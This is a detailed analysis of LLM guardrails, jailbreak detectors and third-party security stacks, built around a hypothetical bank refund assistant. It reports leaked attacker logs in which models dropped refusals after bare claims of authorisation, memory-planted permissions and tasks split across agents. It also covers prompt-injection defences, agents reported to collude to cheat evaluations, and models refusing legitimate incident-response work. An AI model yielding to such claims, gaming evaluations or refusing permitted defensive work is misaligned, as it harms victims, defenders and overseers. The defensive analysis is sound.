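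The seven hours in this example come from a developer's own safeguards, in the area it defends best. The detectors in Nasr and colleagues' experiment delayed attackers much less. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, they raised the median number of queries from 13 to between 21 and 46. For someone typing one message a minute, that is 8 to 33 extra minutes. The medians exclude failed searches, so they understate the benefit, especially for PIGuard. However, three of the four detectors stopped no more than a tenth of the searches.

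A £50 cap limits what each successful fraud is worth, so a modest increase in the effort required may be enough to deter it. But a stalker, a journalist or a bored teenager may be willing to spend a day trying to extract account balances, even for no money.

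## What has been observed in deployed systems

Records of real attempts are needed to find out which attacks people use outside experiments, and these records are scarce. In August 2026, Cisco's threat-research group, Talos, published an unusually detailed set in *Keep going bro, you've got this*. The report analyses files in which coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex save their users' prompts on the computer where they run. The files came from hackers, fraudsters and people hunting for software flaws. A Talos researcher told the news site Axios that the attackers had exposed the files online by mistake (*Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*, 2026).

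Talos describes the collection as "a significant corpus" but gives no total. It does give session counts for three case studies (5, 64 and 2). The case study with two sessions covered more than 4,200 tool actions. Talos writes that most attackers got the models to comply, but readers can't tell whether that means 60 or 95 per cent.

### Claims of permission

Attackers usually claimed to have permission, saying that they owned the target or that the work was for a hacking competition or a bug bounty, a scheme in which a company pays outsiders to report flaws. They were rarely asked for proof. Talos found no sophisticated encoding, and nothing it describes resembles GCG's gibberish suffixes or the thousands of random variations in best-of-N.

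In one case, an operator was building a system to email tens of millions of old addresses and see which still worked. When he asked the model whether this was legal, it replied that the recipients had never signed up for his website and that the emails were close to phishing. He then claimed that the addresses belonged to former users of the site, and the model withdrew its objection based on that claim alone. It even offered an innocent explanation for the dataset names, which suggested that the addresses came from other companies.

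Some attackers avoided having to repeat the claim that their targets were approved. One wrote it into the model's long-term memory, so every new session began with it. An attack toolkit called Hephaestus divided the work among more than a dozen agents, none of which had the whole plan. Talos found little or no sign that any model refused. Glukhov and colleagues had warned that a filter checking one message at a time would miss a harmful task split into harmless pieces, and Hephaestus appears to be an example of this.

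Some refusals held. One model declined to build a fake human-resources form for stealing passwords, and another would not run an exploit against a live website without written authorisation. Others came too late or were easy to avoid. One model objected to helping with a tool for flooding websites with traffic only after writing a basic version. When a different model refused to attack apps on the messaging service Telegram, the attacker switched to one without safety restrictions, which complied.

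A model's developer can seldom check whether a user owns a server, but the bank can check a customer's claim to her late mother's account against its own records, so it doesn't need a classifier to assess whether she sounds honest.

Nick Biasini of Cisco Talos told Axios that companies should build their own guardrails rather than trust the models'. Cisco sells guardrails, so it has an interest in this advice. The logs are not a test of that advice, because the refusals Talos describes came from the models and their developers' safeguards.

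### A thousand sessions from one attacker

Unlike Talos's collection, a smaller one from the malware research group OALABS has the denominator needed to calculate rates. *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* describes the files of a single attacker, who had installed a stolen copy of Claude Code on a server he had broken into. The server's owner noticed, copied the attacker's working directory and gave it to OALABS. The directory held more than 1,000 sessions and evidence of break-ins at at least 14 companies.

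The sessions contained ten recorded policy violations, nine from Claude Opus 4.5 and one from GPT-5.2-Codex. At most about one session in a hundred therefore contained a violation, which is surprisingly low given that the attacker was breaking into companies. When a request was blocked, he reworded it and insisted that he was carrying out an authorised test.

The rate is still hard to interpret. The attacker also used Claude for ordinary tasks, such as editing his CV. The stolen copy had belonged to a software developer, whose own sessions were in the same directories. OALABS describes all 1,000 sessions as the attacker's, but if the count includes the developer's, the attacker's block rate was higher. But a single session can contain dozens of harmful requests, so the rate per request may have been much lower. The log also may not record a violation when a model declines in its own words.

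In the breaches described in Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026), most of the blocks came when the attacker asked how to make money from stolen data. The models often identified selling the data as inconsistent with an authorised test. By then he already had the data, and he eventually got a list of options for making money from it, including extortion.

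OALABS found no evidence that the hacker profited. One machine he broke into held a bitcoin wallet worth roughly $4 million, but he couldn't move the coins because the file with the keys was encrypted, according to SlashGear's *AI Let An Amateur Hacker Breach 14 Companies With Incredibly Simple Prompts*. The encryption, like the refund cap in the bank's payment code, worked without anyone having to judge his intentions.

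Both models were at least a generation old when OALABS published, so the rate may not apply to current ones.

### Who leaves logs behind

Attackers who leave their logs exposed are probably not typical. Suppose 500 attackers rely on simple claims of permission and 500 use elaborate jailbreaks. If 10 per cent of the first group expose their logs but only 1 per cent of the more careful second group do, researchers will recover 50 logs with simple claims and 5 with elaborate jailbreaks. Simple claims will appear in 91 per cent of the recovered logs, although only half the attackers use them.

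The same files also overrepresent attacks that made some progress. Someone whose first few requests fail, or whose account the developer closes, may leave only a short log or no evidence at all. This makes safeguards look weaker than they are. Talos also chose its case studies to cover a wide range of activity, so counting them would not show how common each kind is.

Some cases in the collection provide no evidence about guardrails. A French-speaking attacker harvested passwords and keys from 54 systems, but Talos recovered only instruction files and tools, not conversations, so it is unknown whether a model ever refused. Another attacker was running a fleet of hijacked computers to mine cryptocurrency. His logs show that he used AI to manage servers, but they don't link the AI to the mining software.

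Despite these biases, the logs show that simply claiming to have permission sometimes works on commercial models, and that some attackers need no better method. The bank should include such claims in its tests because an automated search that rewards novelty could easily miss them.

### What developers see

Model developers can observe far more traffic than anyone who waits for attackers to make mistakes. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including spying, fraud and extortion. Anthropic selected the cases because they were notable and new, and it warns that they "aren't typical misuse". Readers can't use them to estimate a rate of misuse, because the share of misuse included depends on what the company finds interesting.

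Only one of the cases involved Claude Fable 5 or the related Mythos models, and it was a case of illicit distillation (training another model on a model's answers). Anthropic points to the stronger safeguards on these models. But Fable 5 came out on 9 June and was offline for much of that month, so customers could use it for only about two of the nine months. Anthropic could also have missed some misuse, and a jailbreak that gets past the classifiers may be harder to notice afterwards.

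Theft of AI accounts appears in all three sets of records. Anthropic describes attackers who stole a company's API key (the password software uses to call a model) and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Talos thinks some of the attackers in its records were using compromised business accounts, and the attacker in OALABS's records had several stolen copies of Claude. If someone stole the bank's key and called the model directly, a guardrail inside the bank's application would never receive the requests. The bank would need spending limits on the key and an alert for calls from unfamiliar addresses.

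Attackers may also target an AI service without trying to jailbreak its model. One of the operators in the Talos logs asked how to bypass billing controls and use hosted models beyond his quota. A jailbreak test would not have shown whether those controls could be bypassed.

Anthropic also lists prompt injection against two kinds of AI software, LiteLLM and OpenClaw, among the methods of opportunistic criminals, but does not say how often it occurs. Calculating a rate would require counting the documents that agents read, how many of them contained hidden instructions, and how often an agent followed those instructions. A count of web pages with hidden instructions would cover only part of this, and most of those pages might never reach an agent with access to anything worth stealing.

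Anthropic's shadow deployment of its newest classifiers had a clear denominator, but its flag rate of 0.05 per cent includes false alarms and leaves out missed attacks, so it is not an attack rate.

### When guardrails block defenders

OALABS also ran into several policy violations while using Claude to build a tool for reading the attacker's logs. It doesn't say how many requests it made, so its violation rate can't be compared with the attacker's. But the episode shows that investigating an attack can closely resemble carrying one out.

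A more serious case followed a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026) reports that the company had 17,600 intrusion logs to analyse. Its engineers asked Claude Opus and Fable to examine the attackers' commands and exploit code, but the models largely refused, so the engineers switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own servers. Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* adds that the switch delayed the response, and that most organisations lack the expertise to switch models at short notice.

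The security company ExtraHop had similar trouble in a laboratory exercise when it asked AI agents to investigate the exploitation of a known Windows flaw and many of the models refused. Most completed the task after the team described it differently, though one major model refused every version. OALABS's attacker also responded to blocks by rewording requests. A safeguard that reacts mainly to vocabulary may therefore take an honest analyst about as much effort to get past as it takes a criminal.

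Security vendors have responded by making it easier to switch models. TechTarget describes software that sends a request to another model if the first refuses it. In July, fifteen vendors formed the Agentic SOC Alliance, which has proposed a design with interchangeable models. The article doesn't report how often refusals interrupt security work or how many firms have changed their systems because of them, and several of the people it quotes sell these products.

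Security firms have reasons besides refusals to use several models. Palo Alto Networks found that no single model detected more than 40 per cent of the vulnerabilities in its tests, and that different models tended to find different ones. Another security firm, Aisle, combines models partly to save money, according to Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026). Some of these firms would probably have moved to several models even without refusals.

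Automatic switching would be a bad idea for the bank's assistant. If a refusal sends the request to a more permissive model, an attacker only has to wait for the second answer. A bank that wants a backup for outages should have the software switch only when the connection fails, not after a refusal.

Anthropic has published some figures on questions that its safeguards wrongly blocked. At launch, Fable 5 was blocked from answering almost all biology questions, and a less capable model answered them instead. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update reduced how often this happened by about 85 per cent in the company's own tests. The biggest improvements were for everyday health and educational questions. Fable 5 still doesn't answer questions on virology, toxicology or molecular design, so Anthropic acknowledges that professional biologists can't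 yet use it for research.

The 85 per cent figure comes without a starting rate, so a reader can't work out how many questions the safeguards still divert, or how many of those are harmless. A similar figure for cybersecurity is even harder to interpret, because some of the improvement comes from a change in the rules. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the next version's safeguards produce 60 per cent fewer false positives, partly because users may now ask the model to look for software vulnerabilities. A bank could reduce its false positives in the same way by raising the refund limit from £50 to £200, without making the classifier any more accurate.

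### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The most expensive consequence of a jailbreak in 2026 may have been the outage of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. On 12 June, three days after Fable 5's release, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both for everyone. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported on 1 July that Fable 5 was available again worldwide.

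A reported jailbreak probably prompted the US government's order to suspend access to Fable 5, although the evidence for this comes mainly from Anthropic. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details, but that the company understood the concern to be a way of bypassing the model's safeguards. A US official confirmed the order itself, according to Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

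Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating how to exploit one. The government acted after it learned of the researchers' report. Anthropic says that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. If so, the jailbreak gave an attacker almost nothing new. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, but it named the models, so anyone with the Amazon report could check its claims.

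Before restoring access, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. That figure covers only the technique the classifier was built to catch. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic doesn't say how much more often, so nobody outside the company can judge whether the change was worthwhile.

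If the bank's assistant had run on Fable 5, it would have stopped working on a Friday evening because of a jailbreak unrelated to banking. No guardrail the bank could buy would have prevented this. Mondaq advises companies to look for model names and fallback routes that still point to a suspended model. The bank would also need a replacement model it had already tested with its own prompt, tools and guardrail settings, because it would have no time to test one during an outage.

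### What would have happened without the guardrail

The intruders in the Hugging Face break-in were AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability. They ran without the cybersecurity guardrails that the public version of GPT-5.6 Sol normally has, according to SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*. The incident therefore doesn't show whether those guardrails work. OpenAI could run the recorded messages through its production guardrails and report that they detect the behaviour, but that would be a retrospective claim by the developer. Agents that were actually blocked might also have changed their approach, as attackers in the Talos logs did.

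The bank, by contrast, has its guardrail on, and its dashboard might show 900 blocked attacks a month. That figure overstates the number of incidents prevented, because many of the attacks would have failed anyway.

The bank could estimate how many of the 900 blocked messages would have succeeded by replaying them in a test copy of the assistant with the guardrail off. If 60 led to a forbidden refund or exposed a made-up customer's balance, the number of successful attacks the guardrail prevented would be closer to 60 than 900. Even that would be an underestimate if some attackers would have followed a failed message with a better one, because the replay includes only messages that people sent.

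### Attacks that nobody noticed

The bank's guardrail also misses 100 attacks a month, which don't appear on the dashboard. They are among the 989,110 requests it let through. Staff could read a random sample of those requests, but they would find few attacks, as the table shows. The table assumes that each request takes two minutes to read and that the reader never makes a mistake.

| Requests read | Staff time | Missed attacks expected in sample | Chance of finding none |
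|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 33 hours | 0.1 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 333 hours | 1.0 | 36% |
| 30,000 | 1,000 hours | 3.0 | 5% |

Reading requests that scored just below the blocking threshold would find more attacks for the same effort. But it would miss attacks that the classifier scored as completely harmless, and an attacker who has searched for a way past the classifier will tend to produce those.

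Software can read everything, but its judgements can be unreliable. The research organisations METR and Redwood, which investigated the Hugging Face incident, used AI agents to look for patterns in the huge volume of messages. According to SC Media UK, they acknowledged that these agents had "significantly worse judgement and reliability than human researchers".

The bank can also trace each false refund or leaked balance back to a conversation and check whether the guardrail flagged it. This gives a useful list of failures, but only of those that someone reported, and a customer whose balance was leaked to a stranger may never find out.

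Biasini recommends decoys, which avoid much of the guesswork. One example in IT Brew's *What’s the answer when LLMs aid cyber adversaries?* is to monitor a block of network addresses that a company doesn't use, because any scan of them is suspicious. The bank could similarly add a few fictitious customers to its live records and raise an alert whenever the assistant looks one up. Legitimate requests should almost never touch these accounts, so false alarms would be rare. Decoys would reveal someone working through account numbers in bulk, but not someone looking up a single real customer, such as a man checking his former wife's balance.

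## Whether third-party security stacks reduce the application builder's work

Reading traffic samples, tracing leaked balances and watching decoy accounts all take staff time, and a bank can't hand most of that work to a guardrail vendor. A security stack does take over other jobs, but it saves the bank work only where the bank would otherwise have done those jobs itself.

| Task | What a stack can take over | What the bank still does | New work |
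|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding what to refuse | Ready-made categories, such as weapons advice | Writes rules on refunds and balances | Translating the rules into the vendor's settings |
| Testing | Writing, sending and scoring attacks | Chooses goals, builds a test copy, fixes faults | Checking the judge's verdicts |
| Running and updating detectors | Hosting, training and updates | Sets thresholds | Retesting after each update |
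| Reviewing alarms | Sorting and grouping flags | Decides which flags are real | Nearly all of it |
| Limiting data and tools | Some checks on tool calls | Writes permission checks in its own code | Limiting the stack's own access |
| Handling incidents | Logs and emergency rules | Repays customers, repairs code | Outages and break-ins at the vendor |
| Answering to customers and regulators | Test reports and records | Carries the legal responsibility | Vetting the vendor |

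### Where the time goes

The bank still largely has to decide what to refuse. Promptfoo, a testing-software company that OpenAI has agreed to buy, calls choosing objectives "step zero" of red teaming and suggests involving security and compliance staff. Forrester's *How To Build AI Red Teams That Actually Work* likewise warns that a chatbot and a drug-discovery engine have different risks even if both use generative AI.

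Software can tune a guardrail once someone has set the target. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) describes a method for choosing a guardrail's system prompt so that the guardrail lets through as many harmless requests as possible while keeping the share of missed attacks below a limit set by the user. Someone at a bank, for example, would have to decide whether missing 5 per cent of attempts to see another customer's balance is tolerable. The method counts all harmless requests together, so the bank would also have to check whether the guardrail blocks some groups of customers more than others.

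Automated testing more clearly reduces the builder's work. The security blog 0x4d31 assumes that a skilled red-teamer can try 50 different attack prompts an hour. Netguru's *AI Security Testing Costs Overview* describes a test of the software consultancy's own sales agent in which one Promptfoo configuration sent 2,550 prompts in 33 minutes, at an estimated cost of $127. At 50 prompts an hour, a person would need 51 hours to send that many.

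Someone still has to check the results of automated tests. In *An introduction to automated LLM red teaming*, Tanguy Snoeck of the security firm NVISO describes a chatbot he built with a deliberate flaw. It could fetch confidential documents and send email, and the application relied on the model to restrict those functions to administrators. The testing tool Promptfoo reported that the chatbot passed 93.33 per cent of its tests. When Snoeck read the replies, he found a failure that the automated judge had missed, which lowered the pass rate to 86.66 per cent. Those percentages fit a run of 15 tests in which the judge missed one of two failures. A stronger search method lowered the pass rate to 73.3 per cent, which would be four failures out of 15.

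The chatbot ran its functions without checking who had asked, a flaw an engineer could have found by reading the code. Adding that check should have stopped all four attacks. The test showed that the flaw was exploitable, but the software couldn't repair it.

A vendor can take over most of the work of running a detector, but a guardrail also adds work for the application builder, who has to review the alarms it raises.

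### What independent studies found

In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) came closest to documenting how builders secure their applications. They interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025, then focused on 86 survey responses about systems in production or pilot use. They asked why teams built agents, how they built and evaluated them, and what problems they ran into.

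The interviewed teams put quality and correctness ahead of security, and got much of their security from limiting what the agent could do. Some agents could only read data. Others had the same permissions as the employee using them, or reached company systems through an interface that hid those systems' details. Agents that served outside customers often followed a fixed sequence of steps and needed a person's approval at critical points.

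Seventeen of the 20 teams had built their own agent software instead of using an outside framework, partly because some companies' security policies prohibited certain external libraries. Such policies could also prohibit a guardrail library.

These results suggest that limiting permissions provides much of the protection in systems that reach customers, but they don't show that guardrails are unnecessary. About half of the surveyed systems served a company's own employees, who are less likely to attack them. The researchers also found many participants through their professional networks and studied agents already in production or a pilot, so they would have missed projects that failed because of security problems. The bank's assistant serves the public and moves money, a kind of higher-stakes use for which Pan and colleagues describe systematic security as an open problem.

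Smaller studies have looked at parts of the work. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) draws on interviews with 19 people who evaluate language-model products, and *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) draws on interviews with 22 AI practitioners. For *Organization Matters* (2025), researchers asked red-teamers whether they used automated tools. Interviews can explain why a tool helps people or hinders their work, but measuring the hours it saves would require a comparison group.

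People don't always do what they recommend. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) reports interviews with security staff about using language models in their own work. Some recommended running models on the company's premises to avoid leaking data but relied on commercial cloud models themselves. Nearly all recommended retrieving reference documents to reduce errors, but only one reported doing it.

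Builders who buy a ready-made agent often can't tell which protections it includes. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked at 30 widely used agents and found no public information for 135 of 240 safety-related entries. Only four agents came with agent-specific safety evaluations. An undocumented safeguard may still exist, but the buyer has to ask the developer or test for it.

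In the 2026 SANS survey of 536 IT and security professionals, 63 per cent of practitioners reported significant shortcomings, including false positives, when AI detects or responds to threats (Help Net Security, *The best defense against AI attacks*, 2026). The survey asked about AI in security work generally, so it provides little evidence about guardrails in particular.

### What customers report

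ASAPP sells AI agents for customer service, so its needs resemble the bank's. *Beyond alignment* (2026), a company blog post from May, describes how ASAPP connected Promptfoo to its own evaluation software to test for more than 50 types of vulnerability. The tests cover hidden instructions in retrieved documents, access to other customers' data and promises the company never authorised. ASAPP claims it can release new features and model updates faster because it doesn't wait for a quarterly security review.

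The claim that a third-party security stack reduces the application builder's work is plausible, but ASAPP gives no staff hours, costs or release times from before and after adopting one. It tracks the attack success rate for every model update but publishes none of the rates. The post also advertises ASAPP's own product.

In Help Net Security's *ASAPP expands adversarial testing for enterprise AI systems*, ASAPP's security chief, Khash Kiani, said that security and procurement teams need specific metrics and regular reports to share with their boards. Some of the work saved may therefore come from having evidence ready when a customer asks for it. ASAPP still did the integration itself and runs the tests within its own development process.

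The consulting firm Milliman had the security company DeepKeep attack an agent Milliman had developed. The agent's guardrail relied on a single layer that classified the topic of the conversation. DeepKeep got past it in almost every category of OWASP's list of risks for agents. The test led Milliman to conclude that an agent needs guardrails at several points, which meant more work for the firm.

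Netguru estimated that a Promptfoo run would cost from $61 for 1,227 prompts to $1,239 for 24,780, assuming 5,000 tokens per prompt and $10 per million tokens. It warns that smaller runs require more manual review and may miss some vulnerabilities, and says that interpreting the results takes experienced security staff.

Professional testing costs far more. In 2025, Forrester told buyers to expect to pay $25,000 for basic automated testing and up to $200,000 for an assessment of the whole application. Labor probably accounts for most of the difference between $61 and $25,000.

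### What vendors' surveys can show

Lakera, which sells guardrails, collected 183 valid responses for its *2025 GenAI Security Readiness Report* between June and August 2025, partly from players of Gandalf, its game about tricking a chatbot. When respondents chose their main challenges from a list, 39 per cent picked a shortage of skilled staff and 27 per cent picked difficulty with integration. A third-party stack could ease the staff shortage, but builders would also have to integrate it. Even with a random sample, the margin of error on the 39 per cent would be about 7 percentage points, and Lakera acknowledges that its sample probably overrepresents people who already care about security.

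A survey for Illumio, a network-security company, found that security teams spend an average of 14.1 hours a week on false positives, according to Security Boulevard's *Survey Surfaces Extent to Which Cybersecurity Teams Are Drowning in Alerts* (2025). The figure is a reason to budget for alarm review, but it covers alerts from security tools in general, so it can't be used to estimate how much review a guardrail would add.

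Demand for these products is easier to document than their benefits. ETR (2026), a market-research firm, surveyed 517 technology leaders and found that protecting language models and generative AI had become their top cybersecurity budget priority. However, companies may spend heavily on these products without saving any time.

### The missing comparison

No published study appears to compare builders who use a third-party stack with similar builders who don't. Researchers could run a good one by recruiting companies that already plan to buy a stack and randomly choosing which applications get it now and which get it six months later. All the applications would keep the same access controls, and staff would record the hours they spend on each of the seven tasks.

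An independent red team would attack both groups with the same budget, because real incidents may be too rare to compare. Researchers would also count the harmless requests that each application blocked, since a stack could otherwise appear to save work by refusing them.

A rough formula for the number of applications needed in each group is

n = 16 × (σ / Δ)²

Each group needs about 16σ²/Δ² applications, where σ is the standard deviation in monthly staff hours between applications and Δ is the smallest saving the study should be able to detect. The factor of 16 gives the study about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a saving of that size at the usual 5 per cent significance level. If σ is 30 hours and Δ is 20, each group needs 36 applications, or more if several applications share the same staff.

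### Arguments for and against buying

A security vendor can learn from attacks on all its customers, while a single customer sees only attacks on itself. The vendor can also apply the same policy to models from several developers, so customers don't have to rewrite their rules when they change model suppliers. *Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering* (2026) reports that existing security controls worked at a basic level on commercial coding agents, and examines whether companies can distribute these controls through the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. Central distribution could spare each team from setting up the controls itself.

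Automated testing also seems to help people who aren't experts in it. 0x4d31 cites a study of 214,271 attack attempts on Crucible, Dreadnode's testing platform, in which automated approaches succeeded 69.5 per cent of the time and manual ones 47.6 per cent. But only 5.2 per cent of the red-teamers used automation, and they may have been more skilled or chosen problems that suited it.

The strongest argument for a third-party security product is probably speed during an attack, because adding a rule is quicker than changing the payment system. The bank can also use the audit records to show when it tested the assistant, what it found and which rules were active.

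A dashboard full of blocked attacks can mislead managers into thinking the assistant is safe. All customers of a popular detector also share its weaknesses.

Synack, a security-testing company, argues that low-cost software may move the expense to manual investigation. Suppose a £100 test reports 40 findings, each taking half an hour to check at £60 an hour, and 10 are real. The total cost is £1,300, or £130 per real finding, and the software accounts for only 8 per cent of the total. Synack sells an alternative to building such tools in-house, but its advice to calculate the cost per validated finding is sound.

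Switching vendors also becomes harder over time, because the bank's custom rules, thresholds and saved attacks may end up in one vendor's format. The bank can limit this by keeping its policies and test prompts in plain files it owns.

A bank that uses a hosted guardrail gives the vendor access to private conversations. The bank should find out how long the vendor keeps messages, who can read them and whether the vendor trains on them. Running the guardrail on the bank's own servers avoids most of this exposure, but then the bank has to maintain it.

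### When attackers target the security software

A gateway or guardrail handles private messages and often holds passwords for other services, which makes it a valuable target. LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that lets applications call many companies' models. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two versions of it containing code that stole cloud keys, database passwords and other credentials. The OECD incident monitor's *Malicious LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromises AI Developer Systems* (2026) attributes the attack to a group called TeamPCP.

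The malicious packages were online for about 40 minutes, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). The company believes the attackers got in through Trivy, a tool it used to scan its software for security problems. Customers who ran LiteLLM's official container image avoided the malicious code because the image installs pinned versions. Anyone who had installed the malicious versions had to replace every credential on the machine, look for leftover files and search old build logs.

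A different flaw followed a month later. LiteLLM's check on access keys was open to ordinary SQL injection, so an attacker without an account could send commands to its database. The Hacker News (2026) reported that attackers exploited the flaw within 36 hours of its disclosure. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency has confirmed attacks on another LiteLLM flaw, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)*.

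Guardrail software has had similar problems. An attacker published a malicious version of the Guardrails AI library on 11 May 2026, and researchers identified it within about two hours, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-45758* (2026). According to the advisory, a review found no evidence that user data left through Guardrails AI's own systems, but data could still have gone directly to the attacker. Earlier versions had a separate flaw, described in the National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-31233 Detail*. Anyone who could publish an add-on in the library's online hub could include a script that ran on the computers of people who installed the add-on.

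A bank that waited a few days before installing any new version would have avoided the malicious releases in March and May, but waiting would have been dangerous with the database flaw, because attackers were already using it. Someone at the bank therefore has to judge each update, or the bank has to pay the vendor to run the software and accept that the vendor can read the traffic. These cases don't show how often security stacks fail, and flaws in closed products may be less visible.

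### Who remains responsible

A company that buys a guardrail doesn't transfer its legal duties to the guardrail's maker. A Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for wrong advice that its chatbot gave a customer. Promptfoo cites the case as a reason to involve legal and public-relations staff in planning tests.

The EU's AI Act would matter if the bank offered its assistant to customers in the EU. Under Article 3, a company that has an AI system developed and puts it into service under its own name is the system's provider. The bank would probably fit that definition even though it rents the model. Article 50 requires providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, and a guardrail product can't do this for the bank.

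A refund assistant probably wouldn't count as high-risk under the Act, but a system that assessed customers' creditworthiness generally would. Article 26 makes companies that use high-risk systems responsible for human oversight, monitoring and keeping logs. Article 25 requires the provider and its commercial suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply. A vendor that refuses to explain its classifier or share its logs could therefore create a legal problem for the bank.

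The bank also has work to do under data-protection law. The vendor usually processes customers' data on the bank's behalf, for purposes the bank decides. The UK and EU versions of the General Data Protection Regulation require the bank to choose a vendor that offers adequate protection and to put the arrangement in a contract. If the vendor leaks conversations, the bank generally has 72 hours after learning of the breach to notify the regulator, so the contract should require the vendor to tell the bank quickly.

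A contract can require the vendor to compensate the bank, but usually only up to a limit. Suppose the bank pays £6,000 a month and the contract caps the vendor's liability at a year's fees. If a leak cost the bank £500,000, it could recover at most £72,000.

### Limiting what a deceived model can do

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends treating a model as one component of a secure system and never as the security boundary. Builders can do this in several ways, each of which leaves them with a different amount of ongoing work.

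Least privilege means giving software only the access its task requires, as with a lookup function that returns only the logged-in customer's accounts. The refund function could accept a payment reference and always return the money to the original card. A false story about a lost card could still mislead the model, but the model would have no way to send money to a stranger. The bank does most of this work at the start but has to revisit it whenever someone adds a tool.

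Human approval can cover actions that fixed rules handle badly. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) recommends requiring confirmation for consequential or irreversible actions on laboratory instruments. It also recommends logging who made each tool call, which tool it used, the checked inputs, the result and any human override. At the bank, the approval screen should take the amount and payment details from the tool call, since the model's summary could be wrong.

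Too many approval requests lead people to click "yes" without reading. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes a review that found users caught between this approval fatigue and uncontrolled autonomy. If the assistant handles 20,000 refunds a month, reviewing each for two minutes would take 667 hours, while reviewing only the 300 most unusual would take 10 hours.

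The bank can also keep untrusted text away from the model that controls the tools. Willison's dual-model pattern, cited in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), gives the tools to one model and the untrusted text to another. The second model could read a customer's receipt and return only a date and an amount in a fixed format. An instruction hidden in the receipt might make the second model report the wrong amount, but the payment code could catch this by checking the original transaction. The pattern works less well when the assistant needs to understand a long complaint, because the useful part doesn't fit into a few fixed fields.

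Builders also need to limit outgoing data. Microsoft advises them to isolate untrusted inputs and use fixed rules to block data from leaving, according to *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (2026). For example, the bank could allow the assistant to contact only a short list of approved web addresses.

Some experimental evidence supports putting rules in ordinary code. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) tested nine defences against an attacker that adapted over hundreds of rounds to extract secrets from a system prompt. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter that checked replies with hard-coded rules had no leaks in 15,000 attacks, which is compatible with a true leak rate of up to about 0.02 per cent if the attacks were independent.

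That result probably depends on the filter knowing which secret to look for. A customer's complaint contains no fixed string for a filter to match, and a model could describe an account balance in many ways. Keeping secrets out of the prompt would protect the bank better than filtering for them. Most of the researchers also work for Swept AI, whose tools the paper recommends for verifying defences.

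A third-party security stack can help enforce an application's limits by holding a tool call for approval or recording the result. A bank, for example, still has to supply the facts, such as which customer owns which account.

### A monthly ledger for the bank

The ledger compares three versions of the assistant, all with the same limits on data and tools. One has no detector. Another has a detector that the bank runs itself, using open-weight models. The last has a bought stack. Most of the inputs are assumptions, which a real bank should replace with its own figures:

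- Staff cost £60 an hour.
- Each detector flags 90 per cent of attacks and 1 per cent of harmless requests. Staff read one flag in 20 and spend two minutes on each.
- One in ten wrongly blocked customers phones the bank, and each call costs £5.
- The vendor charges £4,000 a month for testing. Aona AI, a security vendor, gives a market range of AU$3,000 to AU$15,000, or £1,500 to £7,500 at two Australian dollars to the pound.
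- The vendor also charges 0.1p for each guardrail check, with two checks per request. Computing for the bank's own detector costs £1,500 a month.
- Without the vendor's platform, the bank runs four open-source tests a month at £100 each.

| Staff hours per month | No detector | Own detector | Bought stack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Deciding what to refuse | 10 | 14 | 14 |
| Testing and checking findings | 24 | 24 | 16 |
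| Running and updating the detector | 0 | 80 | 8 |
| Connecting the detector, spread over two years | 0 | 12 | 5 |
| Reviewing flags | 0 | 18 | 18 |
| Managing permissions and approvals | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Handling incidents | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Answering to customers and regulators | 12 | 12 | 8 |
| Managing suppliers and their updates | 0 | 4 | 9 |
| **Total hours** | **78** | **196** | **110** |

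| Cost per month | No detector | Own detector | Bought stack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Staff | £4,680 | £11,760 | £6,600 |
| Testing | £400 | £400 | £4,000 |
| Guardrail checks | £0 | £1,500 | £2,000 |
| Calls from wrongly blocked customers | £0 | £4,995 | £4,995 |
| **Total cost** | **£5,080** | **£18,655** | **£17,595** |

If the bank would otherwise run its own detector, buying saves 86 hours of work a month, mostly on maintenance. Fees offset most of the financial benefit, leaving a saving of £1,060 a month. Buying stops saving money if the testing fee exceeds £5,060 a month, and at the top of Aona AI's price range, buying costs £2,440 a month more than running the bank's own detector.

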